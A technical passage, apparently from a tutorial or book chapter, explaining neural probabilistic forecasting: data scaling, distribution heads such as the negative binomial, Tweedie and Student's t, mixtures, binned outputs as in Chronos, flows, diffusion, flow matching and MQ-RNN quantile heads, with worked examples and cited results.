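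Damato, Rubattu and colleagues (2026), in *Intermittent time series forecasting*, rescale the mean and leave the shape parameter unchanged, which would make the standard deviation 71% of the mean for the fast product. They consider it a limitation that this variance differs from the variance of random draws multiplied by the scale factor. For sales, though, their variance may be more realistic, since a product that sells a hundred times as much does not sell in lots of a hundred. When a series is mostly zeros, its average can be far below 1, and dividing by it inflates the few positive values, so they advise against using it as the scale factor and use the average of the non-zero values instead. DeepAR also avoids this problem, because it adds 1 to the average.

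The second problem is that sampling series uniformly at random rarely picks a bestseller. DeepAR instead picks each window with probability proportional to s, so a product with s = 400 comes up a hundred times as often as one with s = 4. Salinas and colleagues argue that fast sellers can behave differently from slow ones and may matter more to the business. The drawback is that slow sellers have little influence on the weights.

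Researchers who pretrain models on data from many fields usually don't want a series to have more influence because its numbers are larger. A series in watts should not outweigh the same series in kilowatts. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen by accident. If a model standardises its inputs but computes the loss after converting the forecasts back to original units, a series with ten times the spread has ten times the gradient under the quantile loss and a hundred times under squared error. Computing the loss on the standardised values lowered the scaled forecast error in all 24 of the paper's pretraining comparisons, by an average of 18.8% on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark. Units do not affect the gradients of the log loss for a continuous distribution. Moirai, a pretrained model that uses this loss,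 can therefore compute it in original units without giving large series more weight, as *A Comparative Study on How Data Normalization Affects Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) points out.

Dividing by an average does nothing about spikes within a series. Ansari and colleagues handle them by subtracting the mean m of the history, dividing by its standard deviation d, and applying the inverse hyperbolic sine, or arcsinh:

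z = arcsinh((y − m) / d), with inverse y = m + d · sinh(z)

The arcsinh function is nearly linear around zero and grows like a logarithm further out. It turns standardised values of 0.5, 10 and 100 into 0.48, 3.0 and 5.3, so an extreme value has far less effect on the loss. Unlike a logarithm, it is also defined for zero and negative numbers.

Chronos-2 outputs quantiles, which the inverse transform converts back directly. A head that outputs a density can also use the transform, as long as the loss includes the transform's derivative. *GluonTS* (Alexandrov, Benidis and colleagues, 2019), a software library that includes DeepAR, provides transformed distributions for this purpose. A symmetric distribution for z then gives a skewed forecast. For example, a Gaussian for z with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 gives a forecast with a median of 3.6 in standardised units and an 80% interval from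 1.8 to 7.0. As with log sales, applying the inverse to the mean of z does not give the mean of the forecast.

Whether arcsinh helps can depend on how the series is normalised. Vilhes, Gasso and Alaya (2026), in *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?*, trained the same 300-million-parameter transformer with several kinds of normalisation. Arcsinh improved the forecasts when the mean and standard deviation came from all the data up to the current point, but made them worse when they came only from the start of the series. A plausible reason is that a series can drift far from its starting level, so that its standardised values lie where arcsinh is almost flat and real variation nearly disappears.

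### What each change contributed in 2017

Salinas and colleagues compared DeepAR with two simpler versions of the same network. The first, rnn-gaussian, had a Gaussian head and divided each series by its scale factor. The second, rnn-negbin, had a negative binomial head but no scaling. Both sampled training windows uniformly. The table shows average risk, a normalised quantile loss at levels 0.5 and 0.9, relative to the best earlier method, so lower values are better.

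| Dataset | rnn-gaussian | rnn-negbin | DeepAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| parts (1,046 car parts, monthly) | 1.19 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| ec-sub (39,700 Amazon products, weekly) | 1.21 | 1.17 | 0.77 |
| ec (534,884 Amazon products, weekly) | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The count distribution accounts for most of the gain on the parts dataset, where it cut the risk by 17%. On the two Amazon datasets, it cut the risk by 3% and 8%. These figures probably understate its benefit, because rnn-negbin lacked the scaling that rnn-gaussian had.

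Scaling and weighted sampling together cut the risk by a further 34% on ec-sub and 9% on ec. On parts, where sales do not follow a power law, they made little difference. DeepAR added both at once, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. The risk measure adds up the losses of all products and divides by total sales, so bestsellers dominate it, which favours weighted sampling. A measure that counted every product equally might show a smaller gain.

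Some individual results differ from the averages. For the median forecast of total sales over weeks 4 to 15 on ec, DeepAR scored 0.99, worse than rnn-negbin's 0.86. On hourly electricity use, DeepAR's total absolute error was 7% of total consumption, against 16% for an earlier matrix factorisation method. On road traffic, the figures were 17% and 20%.

DeepAR also learned how uncertainty changes over the forecast horizon. On the ec dataset, its forecasts widened around the fourth quarter, when holiday shopping makes sales harder to predict, and narrowed again afterwards. The baseline state space model assumes that uncertainty grows linearly.

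Simpler networks have since matched DeepAR's accuracy. Damato and colleagues tested several networks on five collections of sales and spare-parts data, with more than 40,000 series in total and many zeros. With a negative binomial head, DeepAR had a higher average error than TiDE, a plain feed-forward network, on three collections, a lower error on one and the same error on one. TiDE was also faster because it outputs the parameters for all future steps at once.

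### Choosing the family

The backbone does not limit the choice of distribution. According to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which forecasts deaths in armed conflicts, a new distribution requires changes only to the head and the loss. The choice depends first on the range of values the forecast quantity can take, and then on the shape of the data.

| Data | Family | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
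| Real values with roughly symmetric, mild noise | Gaussian | Extreme values are nearly impossible |
| Real values with occasional extremes | Student's t | The mean or variance may not exist |
| Positive, skewed amounts | Gamma or log-normal | No room for exact zeros |
| Counts with variance close to the mean | Poisson | Most sales data vary more than this |
| Counts with variance above the mean | Negative binomial | Only one peak |
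| Counts with many zeros | Zero-inflated or hurdle-shifted negative binomial | One more parameter to learn |
| Amounts that are often exactly zero | Tweedie | The density is slow and delicate to compute |
| Shares between 0 and 1 | Beta | Exact zeros and ones need separate treatment |
| Yes or no | Bernoulli | None |

**Many zeros.** A negative binomial can give zero a high probability, but the mean and variance then fix everything else. With a mean of 3 and a variance of 15, the chance of zero has to be 30%. A product that sells nothing on half of all days, and has the same mean and variance, does not fit. A hurdle-shifted negative binomial adds a separate probability π that any sale occurs:

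P(0) = 1 − π, and P(y) = π · P(Z = y − 1) for y ≥ 1

Here Z is an ordinary negative binomial. The resulting distribution can match all three figures, and it can have one peak at zero and another at a typical order size. A zero-inflated negative binomial is similar, except that its negative binomial part can also produce zeros.

The Tweedie distribution describes amounts rather than counts, such as a product's daily revenue. It models the total of a Poisson number of purchases whose sizes each follow a gamma distribution. Since there may be no purchases, it has a spike at exactly zero, with a continuous density above it. Its variance is φμ^ρ, where μ is the mean, φ is a dispersion parameter and ρ is between 1 and 2. The "Tweedie loss" in common software only roughly approximates this density, and Damato and colleagues warn that models trained on it give point forecasts.

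In a comparison of the negative binomial, hurdle-shifted and Tweedie heads on TiDE, with ten training runs for each, the Tweedie had a lower quantile loss than the negative binomial at level 0.99 on all five datasets. Results at levels 0.8 to 0.95 were mixed, and on one online sales dataset the negative binomial was the best at 0.9 and 0.95. A shop that stocks to the 0.9 quantile should therefore test the heads on its own data, while one that stocks critical spare parts to the 0.99 quantile has good reason to start with the Tweedie.

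**Heavy tails.** The Student's t distribution resembles a Gaussian with more probability far from the centre. It has a centre μ, a scale σ and a number of degrees of freedom k:

f(y) ∝ (1/σ) · (1 + (y − μ)² / (kσ²))^(−(k+1)/2)

A Student's t distribution has heavy tails when its degrees of freedom, k, are small, and it approaches a Gaussian as k grows. A daily move of at least four standard deviations happens about once in 200 days under a Student's t with k = 4, compared with about once in 16,000 days under a Gaussian with the same standard deviation.

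Heavy tails also make training more robust to outliers. The derivative of the log loss with respect to μ is (k + 1)(μ − y) / (kσ² + (y − μ)²), which shrinks in magnitude once the error is large. When a data error turned an outcome of 16 into 30, the derivative for forecast A, a Gaussian with mean 10 and σ = 2, went from −1.5 to −5. For a Student's t with the same centre and scale and k = 4, it goes from −0.58 to −0.24. The variance is finite only if k is above 2, so careful implementations add 2 to the softplus output for k.

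In *Lag-Llama*, Rasul, Ashok and colleagues (2023) gave an early pretrained model a Student's t head. They chose it mainly for simplicity, since more flexible heads can be harder to train. They also scaled each series by its median and interquartile range, which a single spike barely changes. Few pretrained models have followed them in outputting a standard distribution. Of the 24 in the survey by Stepka and colleagues, three train on a log-likelihood and 14 on some form of quantile loss. A single distribution family may also be too rigid for some data. On stock returns, *DELPHYNE* (2025) reports a worse log loss for a single distribution than for a mixture of Student's t distributions.

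### How a wrong family shows in the forecasts

Some signs that a distribution doesn't suit the data are visible in a plot. A Gaussian with mean 4 and variance 12 puts 12% of its probability below zero, so the lower end of an 80% interval for sales is negative. In DeepAR, this also affects later steps of the sample path, because a draw of −2 sales becomes the next input, a value that never occurred in training.

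Assuming a symmetric distribution hurts forecasts of the upper quantiles more. Damato and colleagues tested a model called Markov Walk, which assumes a Gaussian. On monthly vehicle sales, its scaled quantile loss at level 0.99 was 11.0, compared with 2.6 for a model with a Tweedie distribution. The two models differ in other ways, but the researchers attribute the gap to the Gaussian, which cannot combine a short lower tail with a long upper one.

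Other mismatches show up only when one counts how often outcomes fall inside the intervals. Suppose that the errors follow a Student's t with k = 4 and the network has a Gaussian head. Log loss then fits the standard deviation correctly, but the shape is wrong:

| Stated coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|
| 50% | 61% |
| 80% | 86% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 99% | 97.8% |

The inner intervals are too wide and the outermost is too narrow, so outcomes fall outside it more than twice as often as stated. Someone who checked only the 95% interval would find nothing wrong. More training data would not help, because no Gaussian has the right shape.

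A Poisson head on overdispersed counts always produces forecasts that are too narrow. If sales follow a negative binomial with mean 4 and shape 0.5, they exceed 7, the Poisson's 0.9 quantile, 14% of the time, compared with 5% under the Poisson. Zeros are also six times as frequent as forecast. If the intervals are too narrow at every level, the network may instead have overfitted its training data.

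### Numerical failures

The most common failure is a scale that shrinks towards zero. For a Gaussian, the derivative of the log loss with respect to the variance is (σ² − e²) / (2σ⁴), where e is the error of the predicted mean. A large network can fit its training data almost exactly, including the noise. The errors are then close to zero and the derivative is close to 1/(2σ²), which grows as the variance shrinks, so training keeps reducing the variance. The errors on new data are larger, so the forecasts are far too confident.

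Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, saw this happen with several training methods, including β-NLL. The predicted variances often still ranked the cases correctly from most to least certain, so multiplying them all by one constant, fitted on held-out data, fixed most of the problem. Their method trains the network to predict only the mean, freezes the network, and then fits small variance heads on held-out data. On one molecular property, 200 held-out examples were enough for it to beat networks that learned the mean and variance together. They tested on molecules, images and tabular data, not time series. For a forecaster, the held-out data should come from a later period than the training data. The risk is probably greatest when a large network trains on few series.

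The wrong loss can also cause the collapse. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examines the released code of a neural simulator for robots. The code computed the squared error of a random draw from the predicted Gaussian, a loss that is lowest on average when the predicted spread is zero. In a test on artificial data with known noise, the predicted standard deviation was 22 times too small. The code also had an unused option for the log-likelihood loss, and switching to it brought the ratio of predicted to true noise to 0.98.

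Rounding can also make the loss divide by zero. In single precision, evaluating log(1 + e^a) as written returns exactly zero for any a below about −17. Standard libraries have a stable version of softplus, and adding a small constant to σ gives further protection. The variance can also become very large early in training. To prevent this, *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) suggests clipping the log-variance to a reasonable range or applying mild weight decay to the parameters that control it.

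The negative binomial is prone to numerical error when α is close to zero. Its formula contains Γ(1/α), which overflows, so software uses the logarithm of the gamma function instead. If α is one millionth, that logarithm is about 13 million, and single precision stores numbers of that size only to the nearest whole number. The loss depends on the difference between two such numbers, so it can be off by a whole unit. Setting a lower limit on α avoids this and changes the distribution very little, since it is practically a Poisson when α is that small.

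## Outputting a flexible distribution: mixtures, bins and generative samplers

Some forecasts don't fit any standard distribution. Suppose a product sells about 100 units in an ordinary week and about 200 when a nearby competitor runs out of stock, which the network can't predict. The forecast should have one peak near 100 and another near 200, and no Gaussian or negative binomial has that shape. A network can represent it by combining several standard distributions, assigning a probability to each of many narrow intervals, or turning random noise into samples from the forecast.

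### Mixtures

A mixture is a weighted sum of K component densities:

f(y) = π₁ f₁(y) + π₂ f₂(y) + … + π_K f_K(y)

The components are usually Gaussians, each with its own mean μ_k, standard deviation σ_k and weight π_k, so the head outputs 3K numbers for each time step. It leaves the means unconstrained, applies a softplus to keep the standard deviations positive, and applies a softmax to make the weights positive and sum to 1: π_k = exp(a_k) / Σ_j exp(a_j), where the a_k are raw outputs.

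For the product above, the network might output weights of 0.8 and 0.2, means of 100 and 200, and standard deviations of 10 and 20. The mixture's cumulative distribution function F is the weighted sum of the components' functions, so F(200) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A shop that stocks to the 0.9 quantile would therefore hold 200 units. A single Gaussian with the same mean (120) and standard deviation (42) has its 0.9 quantile at 174, but a shop that stocked 174 units would run out in 18% of weeks instead of 10%. Mixture quantiles usually have no formula, but a numerical search on F finds them quickly.

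Training minimises −log f(y), as for a single distribution. The derivative with respect to a component's mean is

r_k · (μ_k − y) / σ_k², with r_k = π_k f_k(y) / f(y)

Here r_k is the component's share of the density at the outcome. If the shop sells 190 units, the second component has practically all the density there, so only its mean moves. This is how the components come to cover different situations, but it also means that a component far from all the data gets almost no gradient and can stay unused. Software should sum the densities on a log scale, because single precision rounds the density of an outcome 15 standard deviations from every component to zero.

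A component can also collapse onto one or a few training values, since a narrow spike there lowers the loss while the other components cover the rest of the data. Besher and colleagues list collapse and sparse data as the main causes of unstable training, and warn that too many components increase computation and make training less stable. The components need not be Gaussian. They review a wind power model that mixes beta distributions, because output lies between zero and full capacity, and a model of walking directions that mixes distributions defined on a circle.

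### Heads against backbones on stock returns

A mixture head takes few lines of code to add, so it is useful to know whether adding one improves forecasts more than changing the backbone does. He and Zhang (2026), in *Heads, Not Backbones*, tested this on monthly log returns of the S&P 500, the changes in the logarithm of the American share index, from 1871 to 2023. They trained four backbones, TimesNet (convolutional), DLinear (linear), N-BEATS (a stack of feed-forward blocks) and iTransformer, each with a point head, a Gaussian head and a mixture of four Gaussians. To compute a CRPS for the point head, they added Gaussian noise with the standard deviation of its training errors. They repeated the comparison across five test periods, four horizons and three random seeds, for a total of 720 training runs.

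The table shows the percentage improvement in CRPS over TimesNet with a point head, averaged over horizons of 1, 3, 6 and 12 months.

| Backbone | Point | Gaussian | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | 0.00 | +1.07 | +4.16 |
| DLinear | −0.16 | +0.46 | +2.35 |
| N-BEATS | −0.10 | +3.59 | +4.84 |
| iTransformer | −0.11 | −0.38 | +3.02 |
| Mean | −0.09 | +1.18 | +3.59 |

Replacing the point head with a mixture improved every backbone by 2.5 to 4.9 percentage points. The choice of backbone made almost no difference with a point head, but it mattered more when the head output a distribution. N-BEATS with a single Gaussian, for example, beat both DLinear and iTransformer with a mixture. The gains were confined to the distribution, since a test on squared errors detected no difference between any of the 12 combinations.

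The best single result, a 6.42% gain for N-BEATS with a mixture at one month, is weak evidence. He and Zhang computed a 95% confidence interval by resampling the five test periods, and it runs from −2.31% to +3.89%, which includes zero but not 6.42%. They explain that the 6.42% figure averages the percentage gains of the separate periods and seeds, whereas the interval compares average errors, which gives more weight to periods with large errors. If so, the gain probably came mostly from the calmer periods. Their intervals for TimesNet and iTransformer with a mixture exclude zero at every horizon, but these also rest on only five periods.

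He and Zhang conclude that the head matters most at horizons up to three months and the backbone from six months on. They base the claim about backbones on a comparison with classical models. At one month, the volatility model GARCH scored +12.9% with a mixture head, twice the best neural result, and +17.0% with a point head. At six months, GARCH and ARIMA, a classical autoregressive model, scored between −40% and −51%. He and Zhang attribute the drop to forecasts that revert to the long-run mean and volatility. That may not fully explain it, because the TimesNet baseline also explained almost none of the variation in returns. Among the neural models, the mixture was still about 3.2 points better than the point head at both 6 and 12 months. The classical results support modelling volatility well at short horizons more strongly than they support choosing backbones carefully at long ones.

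The researchers repeated the experiment on four daily series, with these average improvements in percent:

| Series | Point | Gaussian | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 returns | +0.02 | +0.48 | +0.97 |
| VIX, an index of expected volatility | −0.08 | −24.40 | +3.84 |
| 10-year US Treasury yield | −2.05 | −4.72 | −0.62 |
| Euro–dollar exchange rate returns | 0.00 | −6.96 | −0.06 |

He and Zhang write that the mixture loses to the point head on Treasury yields and the exchange rate. In their own averages, however, the mixture is ahead of the point head on Treasury yields, though behind the TimesNet baseline, and nearly level with the point head on the exchange rate. The Gaussian's advantage over the point head clearly reverses on these two series, whereas the mixture's just disappears.

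A mixture of Gaussians also doesn't solve the problem of extreme losses. At the 5% quantile of monthly S&P 500 returns, the mixture's quantile loss was 8.9% lower than the point head's, but at the 1% quantile it was 7.2% higher. Far from the center, the widest component determines the mixture's tails, so they are as thin as a Gaussian's. The neural models did not include a Student's t head, the usual first choice for heavy tails, so some of the mixture's advantage over one Gaussian may come from its heavier tails rather than from having several peaks. On TimesNet, using anywhere from two to eight components gave nearly the same CRPS.

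### Bins

A network can also forecast a number by classification. The modeller divides the range of values into intervals, or bins, and the head uses a softmax to output a probability for each bin. The resulting histogram can have any number of peaks.

The best-known example is Chronos-T5, the predecessor of Chronos-2. Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024), in *Chronos*, took T5, a transformer designed for text, and changed little besides the size of its vocabulary. The model works in four steps:

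1. It divides the series by s, the average absolute value of its history.
2. It replaces each scaled value with the number of its bin. There are 4,094 bins, with centres spaced evenly from −15 to 15. Two further symbols mark missing values and the end of the series.
3. It reads the bin numbers as a language model reads words, and outputs a probability for each possible next bin.
4. It draws a bin at random, feeds it back in, and repeats up to the horizon. Multiplying the bin centres by s gives a sample path.

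The training loss is the cross-entropy, −log p_k, where k is the bin that contains the outcome. This is the log-likelihood loss under another name. Suppose the probability is spread evenly within each bin, and bin k has width w_k. The density at the outcome is then p_k / w_k, so

−log f(y) = −log p_k + log w_k

The last term does not depend on the network's weights, so both losses have the same gradients. But binning avoids two numerical problems of continuous densities. Since p_k cannot exceed 1, the loss cannot fall below zero, and a series with many exact zeros can't drive it towards minus infinity. The derivative with respect to each raw output is p_j − 1 for the correct bin and p_j for any other, so it always lies between −1 and 1.

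Cross-entropy, like the log loss in general, rewards only the probability placed on the correct bin, however close the other bins are to it. The network therefore has to learn from the data which bins are close together. Ansari and colleagues found that it did, with forecasts spread over contiguous bins, but they suggest that also rewarding probability on neighbouring bins during training could help where data are scarce.

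**Reading off a quantile.** Suppose the bins have width 10 and start at 0:

| Bin | Probability | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 20 to 30 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 30 to 40 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 40 to 50 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The cumulative probability passes 0.9 in the fourth bin. It has reached 0.75 at 30, so the quantile needs another 0.15 of that bin's 0.20, or three quarters of its width:

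30 + 10 × (0.90 − 0.75) / 0.20 = 37.5

This calculation assumes that probability is spread evenly within each bin. TabPFN-TS, which applies a pretrained model for tables to forecasting, makes the same assumption, according to *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026). Chronos-T5 instead places all of a bin's probability at its centre, which would give 35. With thousands of bins, the difference is usually negligible.

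**Range.** A binned forecast gives no probability to values outside its bins. In the example, even the 0.999 quantile is below 50. Chronos-T5 cannot forecast above 15s, which is too low for products that rarely sell. If a spare part sells one unit every 20 weeks, s is 0.05 and the highest possible forecast is 0.75, so the model cannot forecast the sale of even one unit. The limit also affects series with strong growth. In tests on artificial data, Chronos-T5 continued a linear trend correctly but struggled with an exponential one, though Ansari and colleagues suspect this was because the training data contained too few exponential trends.

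The bin centres of Chronos-T5 are 30s/4,093 apart, where s is the average absolute value of the series. This spacing, about 0.7% of s, is precise enough for most sales data. But sea-level pressure averages about 1,013 hectopascals, so its bin centres would be about 7.4 hectopascals apart, and many day-to-day changes would be lost to rounding.

*Baguan-TS* (2026), from researchers at Alibaba, avoids this by first subtracting the mean of the history and dividing by its standard deviation. The model then divides the range from −10 to 10 into 5,000 equal bins, each 0.004 standard deviations wide. For pressure with a standard deviation of 10 hectopascals, each bin is 0.04 hectopascals wide. The range also suits rare sales better. A single unit sold every n weeks lies √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean, so it stays in range up to one sale in 101 weeks, compared with one in 15 for Chronos-T5.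 However, zero sales no longer fall in the same bin for every product, as Ansari and colleagues had wanted them to.

Adding bins helps only partly, because each bin then contains fewer training examples. When Ansari and colleagues enlarged the vocabulary, the error of the median forecast fell modestly, while the quantile loss improved at first and then got worse. They suspect the quantile loss behaved this way because of how it weights large series, so the best number of bins remains unclear.

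### Normalising flows

The remaining methods start from random noise, usually Gaussian, and learn to transform it into draws from the forecast. A normalising flow does this with an invertible function. Let g map an outcome y to a noise value z, with parameters that depend on the network's summary of the past. The density of the forecast is

f(y) = φ(g(y)) · |g′(y)|

where φ is the standard normal density. The factor |g′(y)| accounts for how much g stretches or compresses the axis at that point. Training has three steps:

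1. Map the observed outcome to z = g(y).
2. Compute the log-likelihood loss, ½z² − log |g′(y)| plus a constant.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce it.

The first term pulls outcomes towards the centre of the noise distribution, and the second stops g from squeezing them all together there. To forecast, the model draws z and applies the inverse of g. With g(y) = (y − μ)/σ, the flow is an ordinary Gaussian head. Putting an arcsinh transform before the Gaussian gives a slightly richer flow, and deep flows stack many such layers with learned shapes.

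When a flow models several values at once, the derivative becomes the determinant of a matrix, which is slow to compute for an arbitrary network. Flows therefore use layers whose determinant and inverse are quick to compute. This restriction lets a flow give an exact density and produce a draw in a single pass.

Because g is continuous, a flow always leaves some probability in the gap between two separate groups of outcomes. Flows also need a workaround for counts, usually adding uniform noise between 0 and 1 to the data. *Autoregressive Denoising Diffusion Models for Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Rasul, Seward and colleagues, 2021) cites both limits in arguing for diffusion.

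### Diffusion

Their model, TimeGrad, forecasts many series together. A recurrent network summarises the past as in DeepAR, but a diffusion model replaces the standard distribution. Diffusion adds noise to real data in small steps and trains a network to undo it. With y as the vector of all series at one time step, its version at noise level n is

y⁽ⁿ⁾ = √ā_n · y + √(1 − ā_n) · ε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and ā_n falls from nearly 1 at the first level to nearly 0 at the last. TimeGrad uses 100 levels, and at the last one only about 7% of the original value remains. For each training example, the procedure is:

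1. Pick a noise level n at random and draw ε.
2. Compute the noisy version y⁽ⁿ⁾.
3. Have the network predict ε from y⁽ⁿ⁾, n and the summary of the past.
4. Use the squared error of that prediction as the loss.

Squared error is enough to learn a distribution here, although it cannot teach an ordinary forecaster its uncertainty. The network still learns only an average, but it is the average noise at every point and every noise level. That average equals −√(1 − ā_n) times the gradient of the log density of the noisy data, and knowing this gradient everywhere determines the shape of the distribution.

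To sample, TimeGrad starts from pure noise and works down through the levels. With ε̂ as the predicted noise and β_n as the variance added at level n, each step computes

y⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ = (y⁽ⁿ⁾ − β_n ε̂ / √(1 − ā_n)) / √(1 − β_n) + σ_n z

where z is fresh noise, omitted at the last step, and σ_n is a fixed number for each level. The result becomes the recurrent network's next input, and the whole process starts again for the next time step.

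This makes forecasting slow. For 24 time steps, 100 noise levels and 100 sample paths, the denoising network must run 240,000 times. The paths can run in parallel, but each still needs 2,400 runs in sequence, compared with 24 steps for DeepAR. On electricity data, Rasul and colleagues got the best results with about 100 levels, but about 10 did nearly as well, which would cut the sequence to 240 runs. Training doesn't require looping through the levels, since each example uses only one.

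TimeGrad had the lowest error on five of six datasets, measured by the CRPS of the total over all series. On road traffic, with 963 series, it scored 0.044, against 0.056 for a transformer with a normalising flow and 0.087 for a recurrent network with independent Gaussians. On electricity, TimeGrad and the flow model were nearly tied, at 0.0206 and 0.0207. On the smallest dataset, eight exchange rates, the flow model had slightly lower error. The flow model also had a different backbone, so these results don't isolate the effect of the output head.

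### Flow matching

Flow matching uses a simpler path from noise to data. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Sundial*, use it in a pretrained transformer that forecasts patches, or blocks of consecutive values. Let y be the real patch, ε a noise vector of the same length, and s a number between 0 and 1. A straight line connects the two:

x_s = s · y + (1 − s) · ε

A point on this line moves at the constant velocity y − ε. For each training example, the procedure is:

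1. Draw ε and s at random and compute x_s.
2. Have the network predict the velocity from x_s, s and the summary of the past.
3. Use the squared difference from y − ε as the loss.

To sample, the model starts from noise and repeatedly adds the predicted velocity times a small step, until s reaches 1.

Sampling needs more than one step, even though the training lines are straight. At s = 0, the noise contains no information about the outcome, so the best prediction of the velocity is the mean outcome minus the noise. A single full step therefore takes every draw to the mean, and the forecast has no spread. If the true distribution is a Gaussian with the same standard deviation as the noise, and the network has learned the velocities perfectly, two equal steps give 50% of the correct standard deviation, four give 72% and ten give 88%. A user who cuts the number of steps to save time may therefore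 get intervals that are too narrow, and should recheck the coverage after any such change.

Sundial reduces computation by separating the backbone from the sampler. The transformer processes the history once, and only a small network, trained together with it, repeats the sampling steps for each draw. Liu and colleagues report that it produces forecasts within a few milliseconds.

Random draws also limit the precision of quantiles. Of 100 draws, 10 on average fall above the true 0.9 quantile, but the number typically varies by 3 either way, so the estimated quantile may be at level 0.87 or 0.93. The same relative precision at level 0.99 takes about 1,100 draws. A mixture or a binned head gives both quantiles without sampling, at least when it forecasts each step directly.

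Liu and colleagues argue that mixtures are too rigid for data from many fields, and that bins make prediction intervals coarse. The objection to bins is weak for a single time step when a model has 5,000 bins, but much stronger for a patch. A joint histogram with 5,000 bins per step would need 25 million cells for two steps and 125 billion for three. A sampler only has to output one more number for each extra step.

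## Outputting quantiles

A quantile head outputs the values of chosen quantiles and assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. If a shop always stocks to the 0.9 quantile of demand, one output per time step is enough, and the quantile loss at level 0.9 trains the network to estimate it. More outputs describe more of the distribution, but their values must not decrease as the quantile level rises, and the distribution beyond the lowest and highest levels remains unspecified.

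### MQ-RNN

MQ-RNN, which Wen and colleagues built at Amazon, forecasts a fixed set of levels for all future time steps at once. Its output is a matrix with one row per step and one column per level. For 52 weeks and the levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the matrix holds 156 numbers. The network computes them in three steps:

1. An LSTM, called the encoder, reads the past values and covariates up to week t and summarises them in a state h_t.
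2. A feed-forward network, the global decoder, combines h_t with the covariates known for the future. It outputs one list of numbers for each future week, and one list that all the weeks share.
3. A second feed-forward network, the local decoder, takes the list for week t + k, the shared list and the covariates of week t + k, and outputs the quantiles for that week. It uses the same weights for every week.

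The local decoder matches each week's forecast to that week's events, so a promotion planned for week 7 can produce a sharp spike in the forecast for that week. The global decoder uses the whole future calendar, because a coming holiday can change sales in the weeks before it.

Training minimises the quantile loss summed over forecast dates t, steps k and levels τ:

L = Σ_t Σ_k Σ_τ ρ_τ(y_{t+k}, q_{t+k}(τ))

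For a pair of levels such as 0.1 and 0.9, with forecasts l and u, the two losses add up to

0.1 · (u − l) + (distance from y to the interval between l and u)

The loss therefore penalizes wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them. Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021) verify this in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* for any set of quantile levels that is symmetric around 0.5. Twice the total loss is a standard measure called the weighted interval score.

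DeepAR trains on many overlapping windows cut from each series. Wen and colleagues instead attach a copy of the decoders, with the same weights, to the encoder's state at every time point, and call this forking sequences. The state at week t depends only on data up to week t, so a single pass through the series trains the model on forecasts from every date. Near the end of the series, some of the 52 target weeks have not happened yet, and the loss leaves them out. A product with four years of weekly sales gives about 9,400 pairs of forecast date and target week.

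A head with a few fixed quantiles works poorly in a recursive model, because a quantile can't stand in for an observation. Suppose sales follow a random walk with Gaussian steps whose standard deviation is 10. The 0.9 quantile for next week is 12.8 above the current value. If a model feeds that quantile back in as though it had been observed, its 0.9 quantile for the week after is 25.6 above the current value. The true figure is only 18.1, because two such good weeks in a row are much rarer than one in ten.

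### What MQ-RNN achieved in 2017

Wen and colleagues tested the model on weekly demand for about 60,000 Amazon products. They trained it on data from before 2016 and forecast up to 52 weeks ahead from each week of 2016. They then changed parts of the model to see what each contributed:

- With a Gaussian distribution for log(sales + 1) in place of the quantile head, the 80% interval was almost twice as wide on average.
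- With randomly cut series in place of forking sequences, the training loss fluctuated more and levelled off early, and the forecasts were worse.
- A recursive model with the log-Gaussian head and cut series was also less accurate, but to the researchers' surprise it had no particular disadvantage at long horizons. This weakens their argument that recursive errors build up.

The researchers suspect that the log-Gaussian intervals were so wide because the distribution's tails did not fit the data. The result is good evidence against the log-Gaussian but weaker evidence against standard distributions in general, since the researchers did not test a negative binomial head like DeepAR's.

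Changing the encoder improved accuracy further. The best recurrent version received the last 52 weeks of sales as extra inputs at each step. The most accurate version overall, MQ-CNN, used dilated convolutions, whose filters skip over time steps so the upper layers can use inputs from far in the past.

The researchers also applied MQ-RNN to two tasks from the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014 (GEFCom2014). Contestants had to forecast 99 percentiles of hourly electricity prices a day ahead and hourly load a month ahead.

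| Task | MQ-RNN | Winner | Second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 2.63 | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Load | 7.43 | 7.45 | 7.51 |

These are average quantile losses, so MQ-RNN would have won both tasks. However, Wen and colleagues computed its scores after the contest, when the outcomes were public. They report that they hardly tuned the networks, but even a few choices made knowing the outcomes could account for a lead of 0.3% on load. The 3% lead on prices is more convincing. Each task involved a single series, so the model did well without thousands of related series to learn from.

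### Between and beyond the trained levels

For GEFCom2014, MQ-RNN learned only the 0.01, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.99 quantiles, and the other 94 percentiles came from linear interpolation. Linear interpolation treats all values between two neighbouring learned quantiles as equally likely. In the upper half of a bell-shaped distribution, values closer to the centre are more likely, so the interpolated quantiles are too high.

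Suppose the true distribution is Gaussian and the network has learned its 0.75 and 0.99 quantiles perfectly. These lie 0.67 and 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. Interpolation puts the 0.9 quantile at 1.71 standard deviations, but the correct figure is 1.28. A shop that stocked to the interpolated value would run out in 4.4% of weeks instead of the intended 10%. The expected quantile loss at level 0.9 would be only about 7.5% higher than the best possible, which helps explain how five levels could do so well in the contest. Still, a shop that needs the 0.9 quantile should train its network on that level.

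Beyond the outermost levels there is nothing to interpolate. Suppose that a head outputs a median of 60 and a 0.9 quantile of 100. Three kinds of upper tail that agree with both numbers give very different extremes:

| Upper tail | Quantile at 0.99 | Quantile at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 133 | 156 |
| Exponential | 157 | 214 |
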